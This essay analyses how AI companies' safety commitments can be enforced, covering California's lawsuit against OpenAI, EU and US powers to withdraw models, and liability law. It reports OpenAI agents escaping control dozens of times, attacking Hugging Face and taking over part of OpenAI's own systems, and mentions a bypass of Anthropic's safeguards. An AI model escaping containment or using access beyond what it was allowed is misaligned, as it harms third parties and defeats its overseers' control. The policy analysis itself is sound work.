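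Much of this comes from OpenAI itself, so the trial may depend less on what the agents did than on what the company knew and whether its public statements were misleading. The two sides seem to differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's published account also mentions an alarm from its own monitoring on 19 July. If OpenAI learned of the attack only from its victim, it would find it harder to defend a promise of constant oversight.

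*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to stronger safeguards.

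OpenAI's main objection is that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major lab faces. That is rarely a good legal defence, because a prosecutor does not have to sue every possible offender at once. Suing one company first could even help general deterrence, since other labs with the same problem may worry that they are next. However, the state has so far sued over an attack with a named victim and worldwide publicity, and it has brought no case over the missing risk tiers. A rival could reasonably conclude that California punishes accidents that make the news but not quieter departures from a framework. That would give the rival a useful reason to spend more on containment, but little reason to keep a promise whose breach harms nobody at the time.

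### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's title page cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the section of the Civil Code that lets officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, and *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, does not list an SB 53 claim. The Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the word "unlawful" lets prosecutors sue over violations of many other laws. They could in principle use it to sue over a violation of SB 53, but the unlawful act Vinyas lists is creating a public nuisance.

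The older laws offer much stronger remedies. The state could have asked only for fines under SB 53, but under the Unfair Competition Law it is asking for civil penalties, an injunction to stop the practices at issue, repayment of the money OpenAI gained through them, and the surrender of profits. It is also asking the court to order OpenAI to end the public nuisance.

SB 53 also applies poorly to the Hugging Face incident. The incident killed nobody, and SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it leads to death or injury. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, but OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes and oversight were broader. The Unfair Competition Law covers any business statement likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that any particular person believed its statements.

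Gallagher complains that SB 53 doesn't cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Unfair Competition Law does, because a policy on a company's website is a statement to the public whatever the company calls it. If the court accepts the state's theory, many voluntary commitments by OpenAI and other companies would become enforceable in California, at least where a company falsely describes its present practice. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company that sincerely promised in 2024 to pause and changed its mind in 2026 may not have deceived anyone.

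Another limit of a deception claim is that a company can protect itself by saying less. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so a developer that had published nothing about safety could still be liable under it. California law treats an obstruction of the free use of property as a nuisance, which is public if it affects a considerable number of people. According to Vinyas, the state argues that the agents' break-ins obstructed the use of property and that OpenAI's unsafe practices threaten Californians with internet-connected devices.

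California's courts have ruled both ways on such claims. In 2017 an appeal court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use in homes, knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance claim against four makers of opioid painkillers. OpenAI will probably argue that a future escape by its agents is too speculative to count as a nuisance. The state will answer that, by OpenAI's own figures, the agents have escaped dozens of times.

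The last probable reason is that the federal government may override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic is before Congress. Federal law can displace state law, so a company tempted to break its framework has to guess whether SB 53 will still apply when a case reaches judgment. If the company in the earlier example saw a 30% chance that SB 53 would no longer apply, its estimate of the probability of a sanction would fall from 3.75% to about 2.6%, even if the law survived. General laws against deception are less exposed, because attempts to override state rules have mostly targeted AI-specific laws.

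### The agreement on OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta already had a promise from OpenAI before the incident. In October 2025, the company reorganized as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but only after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. Shopifreaks describes California's agreement as binding and says it required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. Under the terms OpenAI accepted, this committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.

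The claims in Vinyas's summary do not include the agreement, and the two laws on the title page concern conduct towards the public rather than a breach of an agreement with the state. This may be because OpenAI did not break the agreement. It gives the committee power over releases, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during training and testing, which a review of releases might not reveal.

The agreement may still help the state. If OpenAI violated one of its terms, Attorney General Bonta could presumably sue over that term without having to prove that the public was likely to be misled. He could also threaten to try to reopen the restructuring on which OpenAI's investors rely, which is a bigger threat than any fine in SB 53. But that threat is hard to believe, because reopening the restructuring would hurt many people and organizations that had nothing to do with the violation, including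 the charity that owns part of the company, and Bonta would have to attack an arrangement he had cleared himself.

### What a judgment could cost

The state is asking for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, so the total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, the agents took roughly 17,600 "attacker actions" against Hugging Face. The table compares counting each action as a violation with two other ways of counting. The number in the last row is invented.

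| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each attacker action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading statement | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The first total would be trivial for OpenAI, while the last would hurt almost any company. Large totals are possible. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016 over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. In 2020 a judge counted each misleading communication as a violation and fined the company $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total. An appeal court reduced this to $302 million in 2022. So a fine under the Unfair Competition Law can exceed the $200 million floor in the invented example, which a fine under SB 53 could hardly do.

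It took six years, however. At a discount rate of 20% a year, $302 million in six years' time is worth about $101 million today. The lead-paint case took even longer, beginning in 2000 and ending in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. A frontier AI company that thinks the next two years will decide who leads the industry might apply a much higher rate.

Having to surrender profits could add to the total, but the profits are hard to identify. OpenAI says it never meant to release the model chiefly responsible for the attack, so it could argue that it earned nothing from the tests. The state could reply that lax testing let OpenAI develop its commercial models faster, but the state would then have to put a dollar value on the time saved.

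An injunction might cost OpenAI more than the fine. If the court required a working monitoring system before any test of a model with strong cyber abilities, OpenAI would have to slow down whenever the system was not ready. An order would also make later enforcement easier, because the state would only have to show that OpenAI had disobeyed it, and the judge could then punish the company for contempt of court. But the order has to be specific enough for a judge to tell whether OpenAI is obeying. Vinyas finds California's request somewhat underspecified and notes that some other states asked for more concrete measures, up to a halt on new models until third parties have verified the models' guardrails. Those states, including Florida, built their cases mainly around harm to ChatGPT users, while California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the general public as the victims.

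The lawsuit can affect OpenAI long before a verdict, because the company has to pay lawyers, preserve records and answer questions under oath. The state can also use the court to press for the documents that it says OpenAI withheld. A final judgment, however, seems unlikely to come fast enough to have any effect. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas's summary, wrote that this seems true of the whole case unless the state seeks a preliminary injunction, which binds a defendant before trial.

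### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI made several changes between August and November. Axios reported in August that the company had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether. AiSeek's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026) dates OpenAI's new framework for reporting incidents to 16 September. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, notes that the company announced four outside evaluators on the day California sued.

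| Date in 2026 | Official action | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | | Announces its role in the Hugging Face incident |
| 18 August | | Announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| 24 August | Alabama issues a subpoena | |
| Early September | California announces its investigation | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 16 September | | Announces a framework for reporting incidents |
| 20 September | | Stops training and evaluating its most capable models |
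| 25 September | | Announces that pause |
| 30 September | California serves its subpoena | |
| 1 October | | Ends the pause |
| 14 October | Eight states sue | |
| 16 November | California sues | Announces four outside evaluators |

The table does not establish that official pressure worked, and the dates rule out a few explanations. California's investigation cannot have caused the August pause unless OpenAI saw it coming, and the subpoena of 30 September cannot have caused a pause that began ten days earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives a different reason for the second pause: a research model had gained limited internet access. After the Hugging Face incident, a company might stop training over such a discovery even if no official had written to it. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to stop, since its agents had also taken over part of its own systems.

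The dates don't rule out the possibility that the threat of a sanction affected OpenAI's decision weeks before anyone filed a lawsuit. When OpenAI found the problem in September, it knew that California was investigating, and a coalition of attorneys general had told it that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Managers who might otherwise have fixed the problem quietly could have decided that another escape during an investigation would be disastrous. Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether this happened.

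The lawsuit may not have prompted OpenAI's announcement of 16 November. OpenAI is very unlikely to have negotiated terms with four organizations on the day it was sued. It may have known that a suit was coming and hurried, or it may have chosen a good day for the announcement. Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement with METR a month earlier without facing such a lawsuit, and the White House accord of September had called for all six signatories to accept outside audits. Either California's investigation of OpenAI had also influenced Anthropic, which would be general deterrence, or both companies were responding to something else. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, because there are so few companies and so much happened to all of them in the same three months.

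Some of the changes are substantial. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures should make another escape less likely. They are weaker evidence of whether OpenAI will keep its written commitments when doing so is hard. A better test would be whether its later safety reports include the missing risk tiers, particularly for loss of control, and whether it delays a model if one of those tiers calls for safeguards it does not yet have.

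California's subpoena is a more direct test of official pressure, because the law required OpenAI to answer a specific demand. According to the complaint, the company "failed to substantially comply". If that is true, OpenAI spent the autumn publishing reports about its incidents while withholding the records the state had asked for, and it evidently did not expect the state to make withholding them worse for itself than handing them over.

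## Powers to hold back or withdraw a model

A company that breaks its safety framework in California can pay the fine and keep selling the model. Some governments can make a company withdraw the model. The European Commission has had this power in the EU market since 2 August 2026, and in June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Such an order can cost a company far more than a fine and can take effect within hours. But it deters companies from breaking their safety commitments only if they expect that doing so will lead to an order.

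### What an order takes away

To set a fine that deters, an authority has to estimate what a company gained by breaking its promise. An order to stop selling the model avoids much of this problem, because it takes away the same thing the company gained, which is time on the market. Suppose that in the invented example of the $200 million delay, the promised tests take 100 days and the model earns $2 million a day. If the company skips the tests and an authority then withdraws the model for D days with probability p, the company breaks even when

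p × D × $2 million = 100 × $2 million, or D = 100 / p.

The daily earnings cancel out. A model that earned $20 million a day would need a fine ten times as large but an order of the same length. That length still depends on certainty. If p is 0.5, the order has to last 200 days. If p is the original 0.0375, it has to last more than seven years, far longer than companies keep a model on sale. (The real figures would be less tidy. Customers who leave during a withdrawal may never return, while the first weeks ahead of a rival may be worth more than the later weeks the company loses.)

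Delay also weakens a withdrawal order faster than a fine. At a discount rate of 20% a year, a fine due in four years keeps about half its value, but an order four years late would withdraw a model that hardly anyone still used. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so even an authority that took only three months to act would have withdrawn an outdated model.

The power to hold a model back before release is a weak deterrent on its own. If an authority catches a company that skipped its tests and only makes it complete them, the company ends up roughly where it would have been had it kept its promise. If the authority misses the violation, the company gains $200 million. The company therefore has an incentive to skip the tests unless the authority catches every violation or adds a penalty.

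### The EU's powers

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and applies to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now:

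1. demand documents and information;
2. evaluate a model, with access that the company has to provide;
3. require a company to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
4. fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Refusing a demand for information can by itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

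The maximum fine depends on a company's size, not on what it gained. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, which exceeds the $200 million gain in the example. But the company would keep its promise only if it thought it had at least a two-thirds chance of paying the maximum. An order to withdraw a model is a bigger threat, but the Act enforces it with the same fine, so a company with a very profitable model could in theory refuse, pay the fine and keep the model on the market.

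The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can first open a dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that voluntary offer legally binding. It can do this only after a problem has attracted its attention.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and breaking it is not an offence in itself. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, describe one way to meet the Act's duties. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign or to comply with the three chapters in another way. Meta, which declined to sign, therefore has the same legal duties as OpenAI but has to make its own case that it meets them.

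The safety chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, follow it and give it to the AI Office. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by their own criteria. If a signatory departed from its framework, the Commission could treat this as evidence that the company had failed to reduce systemic risk as the Act requires. The company could reply that it had met this duty by other means, and no court has yet decided how strong that argument is.

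The Code may also help deter managers, who can break a promise and leave the company to pay the fine. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance, and must describe this arrangement in their frameworks. An investigator would then know which part of the company to ask about a missing test. The company would still pay the fine, but a manager clearly responsible for the risk would find it harder to blame someone else.

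### The first requests and the staff behind them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, declined to name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked these companies how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

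The questions about theft cover some of the promises that are hardest for outsiders to check. A company might reasonably refuse to publish details of its security, but it has less reason to withhold them from a regulator. The Commission can fine a company for false or incomplete answers, but it must send a second request before it can fine a company for not answering.

No fine or withdrawal is publicly known to have followed. The European Commission published its report on risk responsibilities in October, and on 27 November it invited experts to a workshop about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its *Call for participants* covers what access these evaluators should have, how long they should stay and when a company may redact their findings. The workshop is in January 2027, so the EU is probably not close to requiring companies to have such evaluators.

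The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If each of them works 44 weeks a year and spends half that time on evaluations, the unit has about 790 person-weeks a year for this work. Among recent outside assessments, METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, and Apollo Research planned about 100 for its pilot at OpenAI. The unit could therefore do roughly 28 studies of METR's size a year, or seven or eight of Apollo's.

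Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, so the unit could examine one or two narrow questions at each of them every year, but it could not look closely at every release. The Act lets the Commission hire outside experts to evaluate a model, which would help if enough of them had no ties to the companies. Even with 36 people, certainty could be high for a missing document or an unanswered question, but it is probably low for an inadequate test of a model that stays on the market for three months.

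Even with more staff, the Commission would still find it hard to decide to act. In December 2023 it opened a case against the social network X under the EU's separate law on online platforms, and it took two years to impose a €120 million fine. American officials then denounced the fine as an attack on American companies. Most frontier AI companies are also American, and the Commission could expect a stronger reaction if it withdrew one of their main products.

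### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government moved much faster. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter suspending all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

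The letter did not describe the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said this method had revealed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

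The department's order had a doubtful legal basis. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used a rule that lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a section about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied to foreigners from every country. The export rules also treat showing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export only if the company releases the technology itself, and someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on this ground, but Anthropic had already complied, and no later judgment could have restored the lost weeks.

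OpenAI was next to hold back a model, after two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. Quartz (2026) reports that the group was to have 20 partners, and that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* announced the limited release on 26 June but objected to making such a process the long-term default. After more government testing, OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had given any approval, saying that companies did not need it. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing.

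Adam Conner finds this denial hard to believe, arguing in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. If he is right, general deterrence worked almost immediately. But OpenAI was already discussing the launch with the government and may have accepted a short delay anyway. Either way, it held back the model because the government asked, not because of anything in its own safety framework.

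### When keeping the promise does not help

The original break-even condition assumes that a company pays nothing if it keeps its promise. That assumption fails when a government can withdraw a model for other reasons. Let p₁ be the probability of an order if the company breaks its promise and p₀ the probability if it keeps it. The company can avoid only the difference, so it will keep its promise when

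(p₁ − p₀) × S ≥ g.

Suppose an order would cost a company $1.5 billion, and the company has a 30% chance of receiving one if it breaks its promise and a 25% chance if it keeps it. The expected loss from breaking the promise is $450 million, more than twice the $200 million gain. But the expected loss from keeping it is $375 million, so compliance saves only $75 million and the company will break the promise. If compliance reduced the chance of an order to 5%, it would save $375 million, and the same threat would deter the company.

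In June, Anthropic had little reason to think that keeping its commitments would protect it. It had said at launch that it expected people to find ways around Fable's safeguards, and it had spent weeks testing those safeguards with the US government and others. The Commerce Department did not identify a broken commitment in its letter. Other companies could still draw lessons from the episode, such as making safeguards harder to bypass or involving the government earlier, but they could not tell from it how strong a safeguard had to be or whether meeting their own published standards would protect them from an order.

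The government later wrote a framework for reviewing models but kept it secret. De Mooy (2026) notes that a group led by the National Security Agency was to receive models up to 30 days before release, with no duty to disclose how it assessed them. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who could read it. Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American secrecy could also obstruct the EU's evaluators.

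An unpredictable power may even make companies less candid. The process that led to the June executive order began when Anthropic announced how good an earlier Mythos model was at hacking. A company has a reason to report less if it expects a frank report to lead to an order regardless of its safeguards.

### Should governments be able to block a model?

These faults do not rule out giving governments some power to stop a model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had called for mandatory testing two days before the directive. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government the power to stop, or at least discourage, companies from deploying models that could well cause a catastrophe. Anthropic repeated its support for such a power when it protested against the June order, but said the process should be set out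 in law, fair and based on technical facts.

In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

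Blocking training would address dangers from models that companies never release, which an order to keep a model off the market would miss. According to Stan, two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. An authority could have ordered OpenAI to withdraw one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on general release. But OpenAI says it never intended to release the model chiefly responsible, so such an order would not have affected it. If every frontier developer had to observe a waiting period, each would lose less by being careful, because its rivals would have to wait too. Preventing a catastrophe is also better than suing a company that could never pay for the damage.

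David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. The concern is reasonable, because a large company can afford the assessments more easily than a new competitor can, and a compulsory wait could protect whichever company was ahead when the wait began. But rules for the most capable models would restrict the leading companies first. Amodei also made the proposal five months after the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market, so Anthropic knew how such a power could harm it.

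Political abuse is a more serious objection, because the June episode made it easy to imagine. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military use of its models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it was hard to tell whether the order reflected concern about safety or dislike of the company. Conner accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. If companies believe political favour protects them, they will spend money seeking it that they could have spent on testing.

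Delaying a model can also do harm. OpenAI argued that limited releases keep the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its wide release were a fairly minor delay for extra testing, but a review without a deadline could do far more harm. Recalling a model that people already depend on is more disruptive, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models. If the developer plans to publish the weights, an authority has to act before release or accept that copies will remain in use.

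### Requiring a court to find imminent danger

One way to prevent political abuse is to make the government persuade a judge before blocking a model. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require this, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

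| | EU AI Act | US directive of June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Department | A court, at the government's request |
| Grounds | A breach of the Act or a systemic risk | National security, without details | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Could a skipped test be enough? | Possibly, if it breached the Act | Unclear | Only with proof of imminent danger |
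| Use so far | No known withdrawal | Two models for nearly three weeks | Not law |

Such a requirement would probably have stopped the June order, given how little evidence Anthropic says the government showed it. It need not cause long delays, since American courts can issue temporary orders within days. But it would do little to make companies keep their promises, because a missing test rarely proves that a catastrophe is imminent. A company that skips a test also deprives the government of evidence needed to prove the danger, so skipping tests may protect the company from an order.

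Congress could also have the court decide a second, narrower question, whether the company completed the tests it had promised. If it had not, the court could block the release until it did, and add a fine or an extra waiting period as a penalty for trying to skip them. A judge could often settle this from the company's records, without having to predict a disaster. The government would also find it harder to punish a company it disliked, because the company could protect itself by doing the tests. But a company could also promise fewer tests, so the law would have to set a minimum.

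## Civil, securities and personal liability

People harmed by a model can sue the AI company for compensation, and investors can sue over misleading statements. These claims sometimes extend to executives as well as the company. Private lawsuits do not depend on a regulator's budget or an attorney general's priorities, which removes one of the four steps between a violation and a sanction. But the person suing must have lost something, and most broken safety commitments cause outsiders no loss they could prove.

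### From harm to damages

Most claims for compensation fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and its developer had promised to test for this behaviour but skipped the test. To win a claim for negligence, the hospital has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the developer owed the hospital reasonable care.
2. Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have.
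3. Causation: proper care would have prevented the harm, and the developer could have foreseen it.
4. Damages: the hospital suffered a loss that a court can express in money.

A broken promise is most useful for proving that a developer breached its duty of care, because the promise shows that the developer itself thought the promised test was feasible and worth doing. American courts usually accept a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although breaking such a rule does not prove negligence by itself. A promise can occasionally also create the duty, because someone who volunteers to protect others may be liable for doing it carelessly if those people relied on the protection.

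The hospital could also argue that the promise was a misleading statement, but it would normally have to show that it relied on the promise. Safety frameworks rarely support this kind of claim because hardly any customers read them, even though they contain the most precise promises. Customers do see advertising slogans, but these are often too vague to be false.

If the developer skips the test and nothing goes wrong, nobody has a claim. The Supreme Court applied this principle strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses claim damages. An AI company that releases an untested model without causing harm is in much the same position as the agency was with the other 6,332 people. A customer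 could avoid this problem by writing the safety commitment into its contract, but the public has no contract with the company.

Tort law therefore makes companies pay for the harm they cause rather than for breaking a promise. In the invented example of the $200 million delay, suppose that skipping the tests adds a one in a thousand chance of $10 billion in harm. Even if every victim sued and won, the expected damages would be $10 million, far less than the cost of the delay, so the company would skip the tests. An economist might add that it should, since the tests cost 20 times as much as the expected harm they prevent. Getting companies to keep their commitments even in such cases would take a different kind of law.

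### A harm larger than the company

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard comparison of lawsuits with rules that apply before any harm occurs. Shavell argued that liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, and that it is cheaper to run because courts only get involved after an accident. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might escape a lawsuit. He concluded that society will often need both.

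AI companies know more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability, but there are two severe problems. Victims may be unable to tell which company's model helped an attacker, or even that a model was involved. A catastrophe could also cost far more than the company is worth.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. A $4 billion precaution would halve that chance, preventing an expected $5 billion in harm, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. But it can lose at most $500 billion, so the precaution would reduce its expected payment from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. That saving is less than the precaution costs. If victims could bring a successful case only half the time, the saving would fall to $1.25 billion.

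Negligence law can work better here, as Shavell showed in a second paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages even if a catastrophe follows, so taking care eliminates everything it would otherwise expect to pay.

| Rule | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Does the company buy it for $4 billion? |
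|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the company could pay in full | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability, company worth $500 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | No |
| Negligence, and courts always recognise the missing precaution | $5 billion | $0 | Yes |
| Negligence, and courts recognise it half the time | $2.5 billion | $0 | No |

Under negligence, the company buys the precaution if it expects a court to recognise its absence at least 80% of the time. A published commitment could raise the expected rate to that level. Without one, the victims have to work out what the company should have done, using technical evidence that the company controls. If the company had promised to take the precaution, they can start from its own document.

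Neither rule solves the problem, raised in an essay in the magazine Noema, that a company has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster might get once the harm exceeds what it can pay. A precaution that limited the harm to $600 billion instead of $1 trillion would save the company nothing, since it would go bankrupt either way.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way around this limit. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary for a general audience, identifies two gaps in American law: plaintiffs have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which punish the defendant beyond compensating the victim. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay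 for risking disasters whose damages no company could cover. A company would pay when the same risk led to a smaller accident.

In the example, the company's assets cover only half of the trillion-dollar harm. Before the precaution, the expected uncovered loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Suppose the same flaw in the model also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, such as a break-in that does $100 million of damage. To charge the company for the uncovered risk, a court would have to award punitive damages of $5 billion / 0.1, or $50 billion, for each near miss. If the $4 billion precaution halves the chance of both events, it saves the company $2.5 billion in expected punitive damages and $2.5 billion in ordinary liability. The total saving of $5 billion exceeds the price of the precaution, so the company buys it.

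The company can pay such an award only if near misses are common enough. If this near miss had a 0.1% chance of happening, the award would have to be $5 trillion, which the company couldn't pay either. With these figures, a near miss has to be at least as likely as the catastrophe. Weil accepts this limit and writes that liability probably will not deter enough if the worst dangers rarely produce smaller accidents first. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would be such a danger.

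A company might also learn to prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a $100 million filter stopped half of the small break-ins but did nothing about the underlying flaw. It would save the company $2.5 billion in expected punitive damages, and the public would lose some of its warnings. When a reader raised this problem in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that it was real and proposed making the award depend heavily on whether the precautions that would prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. That is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to decide how a break-in at one company relates to a disaster that has never happened, and even experts who have spent months on the Hugging Face incident might disagree about this.

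The size of the award would also face a constitutional challenge. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be lawful, and $50 billion for a $100 million break-in is 500 times. Weil has some support from *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But a company facing $50 billion would certainly appeal, and a legislature would probably have to authorise such awards first.

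Large awards would encourage victims to sue. Hugging Face chose a partnership with OpenAI over a lawsuit, but it might have sued if a court could have awarded it billions. But OpenAI could then have offered a private settlement of a few hundred million dollars, which would have removed much of the deterrent.

In a February 2026 talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), Weil added a requirement that companies buy more liability insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the company and could refuse to pay if it broke its safety framework, so breaking a promise would become expensive before anyone got hurt. But insurers cannot cover the whole gap. The world's reinsurers, which insure the insurers, have less than $1 trillion in combined capital, and no insurer would risk most of that on one AI company. Insurers also lack the claims history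 they normally use to set prices. If nobody will sell a policy, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban on the model. Some people would welcome a ban, but it is better to decide on one openly than to leave it to underwriters.

Critics also worry that heavy liability would stop useful work. If the true chance of catastrophe in the example were 0.1% and a jury believed it was 1%, the award would be ten times too high. A developer might then hold back a model whose benefits, most of which go to its users, far exceed its risks. Slabe, who sympathises with strict liability in tort, notes that it usually applies to activities with narrow benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, while the benefits of AI are not so limited.

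Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees and argues that liability deals directly with the core problem, the risk that developers create for other people. Shavell's analysis gives Weil some support on moderate harms, which the company knows best how to prevent and can afford to pay for. For a trillion-dollar harm, it favours regulation, unless near misses prove frequent and courts prove good at pricing them.

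### Florida and the families

The lawsuits that have reached court so far concern harm to individuals. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide, and later alleged that the company had loosened its rules on conversations about suicide. An earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google followed the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. A federal judge let most of it proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement compensates the family, but other companies don't learn from it how a court would have ruled.

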